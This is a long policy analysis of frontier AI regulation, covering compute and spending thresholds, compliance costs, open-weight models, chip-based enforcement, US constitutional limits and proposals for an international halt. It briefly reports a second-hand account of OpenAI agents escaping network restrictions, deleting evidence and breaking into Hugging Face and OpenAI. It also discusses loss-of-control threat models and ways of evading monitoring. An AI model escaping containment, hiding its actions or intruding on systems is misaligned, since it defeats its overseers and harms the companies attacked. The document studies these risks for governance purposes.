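Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research, which would avoid much of this counting. Distilling models or letting them reason for longer does not by itself shrink a company's research budget. The company also knows in advance that the rules apply to it, and the rules can cover unreleased models.

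Bommasani and colleagues warn against relying on general measures of company size. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had fairly few employees for companies of their importance, and DeepSeek showed that a small developer could build an influential model. A threshold based on total revenue could also catch a large bank that was only trying out AI. Spending on AI research is a better measure because it would exclude such a bank, but it could still miss a dangerous model that was cheap to develop.

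The choice between revenue and spending as the measure also affects which companies are covered. A revenue threshold exempts a struggling start-up, but it also exempts a rich laboratory without sales, as FRONTIER's July text would. Legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold to meet opponents' objections, according to a later California Assembly analysis. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape California's oversight for years.

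A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, uses a longer list. Its tests of scale include:

- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, or the same amount in revenue from AI products
- more than 500 employees working on AI
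- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations

In January 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature, described a proposal that would set a capability requirement in addition to tests of scale. A new state commission would set the capability threshold. A laboratory without sales could still meet the tests for money raised and research spending.

Whether a law requires all of its conditions or only one can matter as much as where it sets the thresholds. If a developer must meet both a compute and a spending condition, the law exempts a start-up that trains one large model on a modest budget. If either condition is enough, the law covers both that start-up and a rich company whose efficient models stay below the compute threshold.

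California's SB 27, a bill introduced in December 2026, covers a developer only if it has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). The spending threshold largely answers Sacks's worry about start-ups, since few of them could spend that much. The bill would also cover a company like Anthropic even if all its new models used fewer than 10^26 operations. But it would miss a small team that distilled a dangerous model for $20 million.

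### Capability tests and official designation

A capability threshold can catch the small team's model if somebody tests it. But the developer learns the result only once there is a model to test, which is too late to require better security before training. Tests during training can narrow this gap, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that tests for abilities that could speed up AI research are becoming less conclusive.

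The choice of test also determines which dangers count. Under Executive Order 14409, only cyber ability counts. The AI Act's standard of "high-impact capabilities" is broader, but it compares a model with the best ones on the market and does not name a particular danger.

The European Commission can bring a model under the rules by designating it, even if the model falls below every numerical threshold. It may consider how widely people use the model, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Usage figures help show how far a failure could spread, but they are available only after release.

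Discretionary designation is harder to evade than a numerical threshold, but also harder to predict. The AI Act limits this problem by publishing the criteria and letting the developer contest the decision. The Commerce Department did neither when it singled out Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold concerns only what a model can do. A risk threshold is how much harm people are willing to accept, given its probability and severity. Whether a model crosses a risk threshold depends on safeguards, who can use the model and how many people would try to misuse it.

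Suppose a regulator accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model will contribute to an attack that kills more than 50 people. Experts put the chance at 1 in 1,000 for a particular model without safeguards. If the developer's filters would stop 95% of such attacks, the chance falls to 1 in 20,000 and the model passes. If the developer publishes the weights, attackers can remove the filters, and the chance returns to 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit, even though the model's capabilities are the same.

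No one can yet estimate such probabilities with much confidence, which is why companies mostly use capability thresholds. But choosing a threshold still involves judging which risks are intolerable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the capabilities in company frameworks as ones that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards.

American bills only partly settle what brings a model under the rules. Anthropic's draft, for example, described in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), sets how severe the disaster must be but not how probable. The draft requires an "imminent" risk, but that does not establish whether a 1% chance is enough or a 40% chance is needed, and the two would call for very different decisions.

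Companies have the best information for estimating the probability of harm, but they are poorly placed to decide how much risk is acceptable, because they profit from a release while others bear much of the risk. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies still make that decision first, and the AI Office can challenge it. California may go further, since its Government Operations Agency recommended in November 2026 that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

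A public authority would be no better at predicting disasters, and it could set the acceptable level of risk too low out of caution or too high under industry pressure. But it can publish that level and hear from the people who would bear the risk. It could then translate the level into capability thresholds and required safeguards, which testers can check more easily than the probability of a catastrophe. As evidence improved, officials could revise the thresholds without changing how much risk the public had to accept.

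## What the rules cost

The threshold legislators set also determines who pays for tests, audits and paperwork. Available estimates suggest that large developers can easily afford these. Waiting for permission to release a model can cost them much more.

### Staff, tests and audits

The EU's Code of Practice does not estimate the cost of following it. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* finds only a remark that assessing and reducing systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources". The paper also cites a German government estimate of about $600,000 up front and $100,000 a year, but for high-risk uses of AI, not frontier models.

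The most detailed estimate predates the Code. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with a strict draft of the Act from the European Parliament, using published salaries, expert interviews and the cost of similar checks on cars and medical devices. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months.

| | Model trained with 10^24 operations | Model trained with 10^26 operations |
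|---|---|---|
| Extra internal tests | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | about €0.8 million | about €1.4 million |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €1,993 million |
| Compliance as a share of all spending on the model | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The nonprofit used these results to argue for stricter rules. Its estimate leaves out some of the Code's requirements, such as protecting a model against a well-funded team of hackers. Still, Brundage judged in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that even the most intensive requirements of that draft were mostly feasible for big companies.

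The percentages also look small because the investment includes the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for its next model. *SB 53 FAQs*, a guide to a 2025 draft of the California law, cites an estimate by Heim and Koessler that a training run of 10^26 operations cost $70 million in mid-2024. Compliance costs of €1.4 million would be about 2% of that.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the cost of GPT-4's training run at $41 million and quotes Amodei's prediction that frontier models would cost about $1 billion to train in 2024 and the next generation about $10 billion. The same compliance bill would be about 0.15% of the cost of a $1 billion training run.

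The closest official US estimate is for a rule the Commerce Department proposed under Biden's executive order. The rule would have required quarterly reports on powerful models. The department expected the reporting to take 5,000 hours a year in total for up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. At $100.61 an hour, the rate a California study used for lawyers, that is about $33,500 a year per company.

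Three industry groups called the official figure far too low, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year, but her company does not build frontier models. The article also includes estimates from three chatbots, which ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year. These are guesses, but even 1,140 hours at the lawyers' rate would cost only about $115,000.

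No comparable estimate seems to exist for SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. SB 53 requires similar regular summaries, along with a safety framework that most large developers had already written. FRONTIER would add a yearly audit for large developers, which Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation expects to be fairly light work compared with the verifiers' assessment of the largest developers.

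A rough calculation suggests companies in FRONTIER's top tier could afford to pay for a verifier. Each has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. If a company's verifier employed 20 people at €425,000 each, the highest salary in The Future Society's estimate, their salaries would cost about €8.5 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of the company's annual AI development spending.

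Companies may care more about what auditors get to see. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the only outside investigation took three researchers six days, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). That took little staff time, but the researchers could examine only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report.

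Goyal and colleagues tested whether more data or computing power can make up for limited access to a model. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of a model's inner workings they could see. When the auditors estimated whether a model treated two groups differently, more queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access. But when the auditors tried to catch a developer reporting false answers, access was decisive. A company worried about trade secrets could therefore offer auditors more queries instead of deeper access for some tests, but not for those that check its honesty. Most of the models in these experiments were small, so the trade-offs may differ for frontier models.

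The paperwork may also get cheaper. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that future AI systems will be able to do many compliance tasks cheaply and on their own. Automation would not shorten the wait for an official's decision, and someone would still have to check any report a model wrote about itself.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a new model would bring in $5 million a day. A 30-day wait would postpone $150 million in revenue, about a hundred times The Future Society's estimate for its largest model. The company would not lose all of that, because some customers would use an older model or buy the new one later.

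An approval rule also delays every model, including the harmless ones, to catch the few that are dangerous, and the public has to wait for any benefits. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* cites Adam Thierer's defence of "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat. Laws would then target specific abuses.

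In cybersecurity, a delay can be dangerous because a model that finds software flaws helps defenders repair them, and attackers may already have other tools. *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts demanded that the government reverse the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Their protest is evidence that they expected harm, but it does not measure how many flaws went unrepaired. Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same tasks. This weakens the government's case for the suspension, but it also suggests that defenders lost less than they feared, at least on those tasks.

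A delay can help defenders if they get the model first. If a model finds a flaw on its first day and the repair takes 20 days, an immediate public release gives attackers 20 days to use the flaw. With a 30-day preview, defenders can finish the repair before the public gets the model. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 worked roughly like this. The benefit goes mainly to software the chosen partners maintain, so a hospital or a volunteer project outside the group may get little from it. The June suspension did not give defenders even this head start, because Anthropic shut off the model for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*), including its security partners.

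### Large and small developers

The Future Society's figures support the common complaint that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller developers. It estimates that the larger model requires 33 times as much investment as the smaller one, but that compliance costs only 1.7 times as much. On 30 November, David Sacks made this argument against Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 operations, saying that richer laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small firms and independent developers (EconoTimes).

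He has a point about that threshold if it applies regardless of company size. At the mid-2024 price, a training run of 10^25 operations would cost only about $7 million. The Future Society's estimate implies compliance costs of about €1 million for such a model, roughly a seventh of the cost of the run, which would be a serious burden for a start-up.

Evidence from other industries is less clear. Economists Trebbi and Zhang found that US workplaces with around 500 employees devote a larger share of their spending to compliance than smaller or larger ones do. Very small firms may be exempt from many rules, while a growing firm becomes subject to them before it is large enough to spread the cost. A growing AI developer could face the same problem just after it crosses a threshold.

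How much this matters depends on how many companies a rule covers:

| Threshold | Companies covered | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 6 | The Future Society, December 2023 |
| 10^25 operations | 2, one of them unconfirmed | The Future Society, December 2023 |
| SB 53 draft: 10^26 operations and revenue above $100 million | 2 publicly known, OpenAI and xAI | *SB 53 FAQs*, mid-2025 |
| SB 53 as signed: 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | About 5 to 8 | Brookings |

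The count in Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* is uncertain because the article also says no existing model had reached 10^26 operations, in which case SB 53 would cover nobody. The counts for 10^24 and 10^25 are three years old and probably far too low. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) gives no exact count for that bill but quotes a cosponsor who expects it to cover only a "handful of companies".

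Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that backs start-ups, argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that many state AI bills burden small developers, even those with no ties to the state. That is a weak objection to SB 53, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Exempting developers below a spending or revenue threshold addresses most of the complaint about fixed costs.

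Incumbents may also shape the rules to their own advantage. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sacks told the two companies in September that they could slow down without a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also objected to an approval process that would replace product liability and questioned the independence of the evaluator METR.

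The suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement among competitors to hold back products can keep prices high and newcomers out. But so far, industry influence seems to have mostly weakened the rules. California's legislators reduced SB 53's penalties and dropped its compulsory audits, and Anthropic's draft federal bill would let officials block a model only in an emergency. Private verifiers could weaken the rules further. King expects verifiers to compete on speed and price as well as quality, which would lower costs but could also reward the least demanding verifier.

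Sacks's preferred alternative, product liability, does not require anyone to wait for approval. Constantin compares it with an EU law that, from 9 December 2026, treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person need not prove that the maker was careless. But the EU uses liability alongside the AI Act. Liability also has fixed costs, such as insurance or a long lawsuit, that a start-up may struggle to pay.

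### Open-weight models

A company that sells access to a model keeps the weights on its own servers, so if users find a dangerous jailbreak, it can change the filters, block those users or shut the model down. Once a company publishes the weights, people can download copies that it cannot delete, and anyone with a copy can train away the model's refusals and publish the result.

An approval rule is much harder for open-weight models to meet because their developers can't fix the copies other people hold. Suppose a flaw causes $10 million in damage each week until it is fixed. If the developer of a closed model fixes it in two weeks, the damage is $20 million. If people keep using flawed copies of an open-weight model for two years, the damage is about $1 billion. A regulator who wanted the same expected harm from both models could accept only about a fiftieth the chance of such a flaw in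 the open-weight one. Few tests could provide that much confidence, so its developer might never get approval.

Liability can have a similar effect. If the SAFE AI draft's liability rule extended to copies modified by strangers, a company that published its weights would be responsible for systems it could neither monitor nor stop, and its lawyers would probably advise against publishing.

The rules could also cover people who modify a model. FRONTIER's July text counts the computing used for the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or other "substantial modification" (U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026)). On one reading, a start-up that modified a downloaded model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would become a frontier developer, even if its own work took very little computing. It would then have to publish a report and could be fined up to $1 million a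 day for failing to. Officials would have 180 days to define a substantial modification, and their definition could exclude ordinary fine-tuning.

Several provisions are meant to ease the burden on open-weight developers. Under the 2025 draft of SB 53, their safety policies needed a shutdown procedure only for copies they controlled, and they faced no penalty for failing to report incidents they could not have known about. But they had to publish the same safety policies and model reports as everyone else. The EU's Code waives its security requirements for a model weaker than one that people can already download, since thieves would gain little from stealing it.

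Staged release is another option. A developer could offer a model through an API during a monitoring period like the one Anderljung and colleagues suggested, then publish the weights only if no serious problem appeared. Monitoring would not reveal everything people could do by retraining the model, and the model could be outdated by the time its weights were published. But researchers and small companies would eventually get the weights, which they would not under a permanent refusal.

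### Competition with other countries

Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, argues that compliance costs and the risk of fines could discourage American companies from investing in AI and so weaken their country's lead over China. American companies supply most of the AI models and systems sold in the EU, so they bear most of the burden. The worry is greater for a strict American law because it would apply to American developers wherever they sold their models, while a Chinese company that stayed out of the United States could ignore it.

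The compliance estimates give little support to this fear, because a cost of 2% or less of a training run is unlikely to decide which country leads. The EU's rules also apply to Chinese companies that offer models there, so they do not favour Chinese companies over American ones in that market. China itself requires clearance for public AI services, yet its best developers had largely caught up with American ones by early 2025.

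Delays could matter more, depending on what they delay. If a company continues its research during a 30-day wait before each release, every model arrives 30 days late, but the delays do not accumulate. A short wait may also slow foreign competitors, because a public release lets competitors learn from a model's answers. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary API access can be enough to distil a frontier model.

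A limit on training or automated research slows the work that produces the next model. If such a limit cut an American company's rate of progress by a fifth, a foreign competitor at full speed would gain the equivalent of more than two months every year. The objection is therefore much stronger against rules on the pace of development than against audits or a short test before release. If American developers stopped publishing open-weight models, people could still download Chinese ones. The danger would remain, and the United States would lose influence over the tools that others build on.

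### Whether clear rules help companies

Supporters say regulation can also benefit the industry. Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with a promise of "clear rules of the road" and continued American leadership, according to his office. Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes independent verification, says the bill is designed to earn public trust. Even some free-market advocates accept part of this argument. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules.

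How the companies reacted to the government's interventions in June 2026 partly supports the claim about clear rules. Anthropic held urgent talks with the Commerce Department after losing its newest models with almost no warning, and asked for a fair and transparent statutory process. OpenAI accepted a limited preview of GPT-5.6 but did not want case-by-case clearance to become the norm. Both had reason to prefer a published procedure, because a company can plan a launch around a 30-day review but not around a letter that could arrive at any time.

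This is evidence that companies dislike unpredictable power, but it does not show that they welcome strict rules. Anthropic later circulated a bill with a narrow test for blocking a model, and OpenAI proposed reviews that could not stop a release. The evidence also does not show that regulation raises customers' trust or increases investment. Showing either would require comparing similar companies with and without the rules. A published rule can also leave a company uncertain if officials have no deadline, as Apple found during its 17-month wait in China.

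## Whether the rules can be enforced, and the case for a halt

A rule that officials cannot enforce gives an advantage to companies that ignore it, because only those that comply spend money on testing and delay their releases. To enforce the rules, a government has to find out who is training large models, check what those developers report and employ people who can evaluate it. It also needs penalties severe enough to deter a rich company and some way to make developers abroad comply.

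### Following the chips

A frontier training run is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Few companies can supply the chips. According to Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods on the nuclear exporters' control list has six to 59 manufacturers.

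*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collects proposals for using this bottleneck. Chip makers and sellers would report who buys their products. Cloud companies would check their customers' identities, as banks do, and report how much computing power each customer uses. If an owner doesn't report a data centre, officials could look for it in satellite images, electricity records and customs data, then send inspectors.

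An owner could still lie about what the chips are doing. Belfield describes a check in which an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips and times their replies. A late reply may mean the chip is busy with undeclared work. If a company says that 10,000 chips are idle but secretly trains a model on 500 of them, a check of 60 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 500. The auditor learns only that the chip was busy, so someone has to investigate why. CAISI, with its budget of about $15 million, could not carry out many of these investigations.

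Chips also give governments leverage over foreign developers. Belfield proposes an agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its AI rules. At home, a government could refuse large concentrations of chips to any company that rejected oversight.

This hold weakens as training needs less computing power. Belfield says his scheme would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread a training run across many sites. The hold also does little about chips already sold, or about a country that makes its own. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that it cannot undo the release of an open-weight model either, so export controls have to work at an earlier chokepoint.

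### Fines measured against revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported in November. That is about $185 million a day.

| Maximum penalty | Equivalent in Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53: $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act: $3 million for a repeat violation | 23 minutes |
| FRONTIER, July text, reporting and auditing duties: $1 million per violation per day | 0.5% of each day's revenue |
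| FRONTIER, July text, breach of an emergency order: $10 million per violation per day | 5% of each day's revenue |
| EU AI Act: 3% of annual turnover | 11 days |

The last row assumes four quarters like this one, or $68 billion a year, which would make the maximum European fine about $2 billion.

A fixed fine also deters a company less as the company grows. A year earlier, Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, and a fine of $1 million a day would have taken more than 6% of it. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would increase as the company grew, without a new law.

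Suppose a new model brings in a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, or $37 million a day. The company would earn enough to pay a daily fine of $1 million in about 40 minutes. An order to stop the release would cost it $37 million in revenue each day, and after 55 days the total would match the largest European fine. The lost profit would be smaller than the lost revenue, but the power to stop a release is still a much stronger threat than the daily fine.

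The power to stop a release is too strong for small breaches. Officials are unlikely to pull a popular model because a report arrived three days late, and companies know that. A regulator also needs turnover-based fines for ordinary violations.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

A sanction has no force if a court strikes down the rule it enforces. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and requiring a licence to publish is one of the oldest forms of censorship. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether the amendment protects AI models.

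Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, start from a 1990s case about Snuffle, an encryption program that an academic named Bernstein wrote and needed a government licence to publish abroad. A district court agreed with him that software could be academic expression. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit excluded object code, which instructs machines and communicates nothing to people. Mark and Scher infer that training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, are probably protected speech and that weights are probably not. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, takes the same view of weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that humans do not write weights and cannot read them.

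Scholars disagree more about what a model produces. Mark and Scher think that text a person writes with a model is probably that person's speech, but the Lawfare essay argues that models are built to produce statements that neither the developer nor the user has thought of or believes. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, and according to another Lawfare essay, language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech".

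If a court accepted that claim, it would apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly tailored rule. Courts have often applied a milder test to software, which requires only an important interest and a reasonable fit. A safety rule might survive either test. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government bar a charity from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that an attack was near. Mark and Scher see a close parallel in models that help people make biological weapons, but they expect some judges to find the risk of losing control of AI too speculative.

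Even if models are speech, a licence can be lawful with the right safeguards, which Mark and Scher list as clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify refusal. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, would build such protections into any licensing scheme, whether or not weights are speech. The White House framework of August 2026 would have trouble meeting the requirement for clear standards because, as Conner noted in October, outsiders could not even tell which models it covered. MONITOR looks vulnerable on the government's burden to justify refusal, since a model would stay off the market without any finding that it was dangerous. FRONTIER comes closer to meeting that burden, because the government would have to support an emergency order with evidence.

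An agency also needs clear authority. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to be explicit when it gives an agency power over a matter of great economic or political importance, and in 2024 they stopped deferring to an agency's own reading of its powers. Mark and Scher find that no existing agency has the authority to license frontier models, so Congress would have to grant it.

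Ordinary rulemaking is slow. A major rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 60 days in public comment and 90 days in a second review. In those eight months, the computing needed for a given ability would fall by about half, even if algorithms became only three times as efficient each year. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this procedure. This would let officials keep up, but it would also remove the stage at which small developers and critics can object.

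A company that has invested in an approved model may have a property interest in it. In that case, the government would generally have to give the company notice and a hearing before revoking the licence. Courts allow exceptions for urgent danger, as when officials seize diseased food. Mark and Scher also suggest licences that expire, so that no developer acquires a permanent entitlement. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a revised version of their paper, concludes that whatever protection speech law gives to models "does not foreclose regulation".

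### What a rule on public release misses

Legislators like to tie rules to public release because everyone can see when it happens, but a model can do damage from inside its developer's network long before then. In *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders gives a second-hand account of the attack on Hugging Face. He says that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents got around the restrictions that kept them off the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and deleted evidence. He says they also broke into another company and then into OpenAI itself.

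A release rule can even make this problem worse. If approval takes months but internal use is unrestricted, a company has a reason to keep its best model to itself and use it to build the next one. Rules for internal use need an earlier trigger, such as the start of training or the first use by staff, and someone with enough access to the company to see when that happens.

Theft leaves the same gap, because a thief can use a model without seeking approval. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model with 400 billion parameters take up 400 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. RAND describes five levels of security for weights. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not the best state hackers. Companies have improved their security since then. But a test before launch comes too late if somebody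 copied the model a month earlier. Only a security rule that applies from the start of training can prevent that theft.

### The argument for a halt

Advocates of a halt think that even well-enforced thresholds would fail against superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at all intellectual work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of this danger, makes the case in detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that no one knows how to give such a system goals compatible with human survival. Engineers do not write a model's goals, which instead result from training that adjusts up to trillions of numbers. Nobody can read those numbers well enough to predict what the model would do in a new situation.

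On this view a licence means little, because neither the developer nor the regulator knows how to make the system safe. No known test could show that it is safe. Scholefield and colleagues report that Britain's AISI has said its own evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Aviation regulators learned from crashes, but AI regulators could not do the same after an accident that permanently ended human control. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable.

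Supporters of a halt want it to begin before a dangerous model is trained, because nobody can predict which training run will produce one. Once such a model exists, governments have to control every use of it as well as every new training run. The model might also automate AI research and find algorithms that make limits on chips useless.

Competition is the other reason to distrust thresholds. A company that reaches one has spent heavily and has rivals close behind, so it has a strong incentive to decide that the threshold was in the wrong place. Anthropic cited competition as its main reason for dropping its promise to pause. Its chief executive now concedes part of the argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns of a commercial race to the bottom and says capabilities must advance more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent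 AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) calls for a prohibition now, before another warning shot.

### MIRI's proposed agreement

The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ban would start at a hundredth of the American threshold and would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 and trained with about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

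Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% of top speed, a hidden cluster of 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

Better algorithms would erase that margin. Scher and colleagues assume that they cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. To keep the same protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three, so governments would end up monitoring home computers. The agreement therefore also bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence, and uses interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. The coalition would start with export controls and sanctions against a country that refused to join, and could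 go on to disrupt its AI project.

The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting it after researchers had solved alignment problems reliably for years and agreed on which methods work.

### Feasibility and power

MIRI estimates that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company might catch up in six months, and that if both countries paused, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. The halt therefore has to be worldwide, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for that does not exist. World leaders called for restraint at the United Nations in September 2026. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their words on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but asked for practical solutions.

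The ban on research is the weakest part. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses two facts that would help inspectors: researchers need computing power to test ideas, and few people can advance the frontier. It also predicts that AI will automate much of the work, after which a shortage of experts would no longer slow a secret project.

American law is a further obstacle, as Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI proposal, explains in a paper with Mark. A ban on publishing research is a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to prove "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. Mark and Scher doubt that a speculative danger, even of extinction,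 would meet the standard. A treaty would not help, since it cannot override the Constitution.

Smaller pauses avoid many of these problems. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, defends a pause that one company begins on its own terms and ends if no one follows. The company's staff would meanwhile move to alignment and product work. Anthropic's six-week delay in November was similar in some respects. Such a pause costs less and needs no treaty, but it achieves little if competitors carry on.

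Critics also fear what governments would do with the power to monitor chips, approve training and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues accept the risk but think the present course is worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That answer is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, the world would live with the surveillance for a long time and get little protection in return. Their main safeguards are narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries, yet the agreement would start with an executive council of only two countries, one of them authoritarian.

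A long halt would also lead to preventable deaths if Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Specialised medical models could still provide some of that benefit, though nobody knows how much.

### A treaty that pauses development only when necessary

Thresholds can also be a way to reach a pause. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), an Anthropic employee writing for himself, treats safety as dependent on three things: progress in safety methods, the ability to measure risk, and the ability to hold back development. A government that has chip records, inspectors and the legal power to stop training can pause development quickly when the evidence justifies it.

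Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty under which government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and test models above it at intervals during training. If they found an unacceptable risk, the country concerned would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors would examine security and management, and cloud companies would report on their customers. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and would need both the United States and China to take part.

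Earlier proposals for international agreements set their first threshold between 10^21 and 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The burden of proof probably matters more than the exact threshold. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be "convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk". If no test can convince them about the most capable models, those models stay paused, and the treaty comes close to MIRI's halt. If officials must instead prove danger, they would have to let almost every model through when results are as ambiguous as those from Anthropic's biology trials. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti, a researcher who suggests designing tests that would persuade anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether novices with a model can make a biological weapon. Such trials are slow, though, as Anthropic found.

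Both treaties need many of the same first steps. Scher and colleagues would also begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and work up to the full ban, so people who favour either plan could back a chip register and inspections now. Supporters of the two plans disagree about how long the later steps can wait. MIRI fears that each year of delay will mean more chips to find and more governments with secret data centres.
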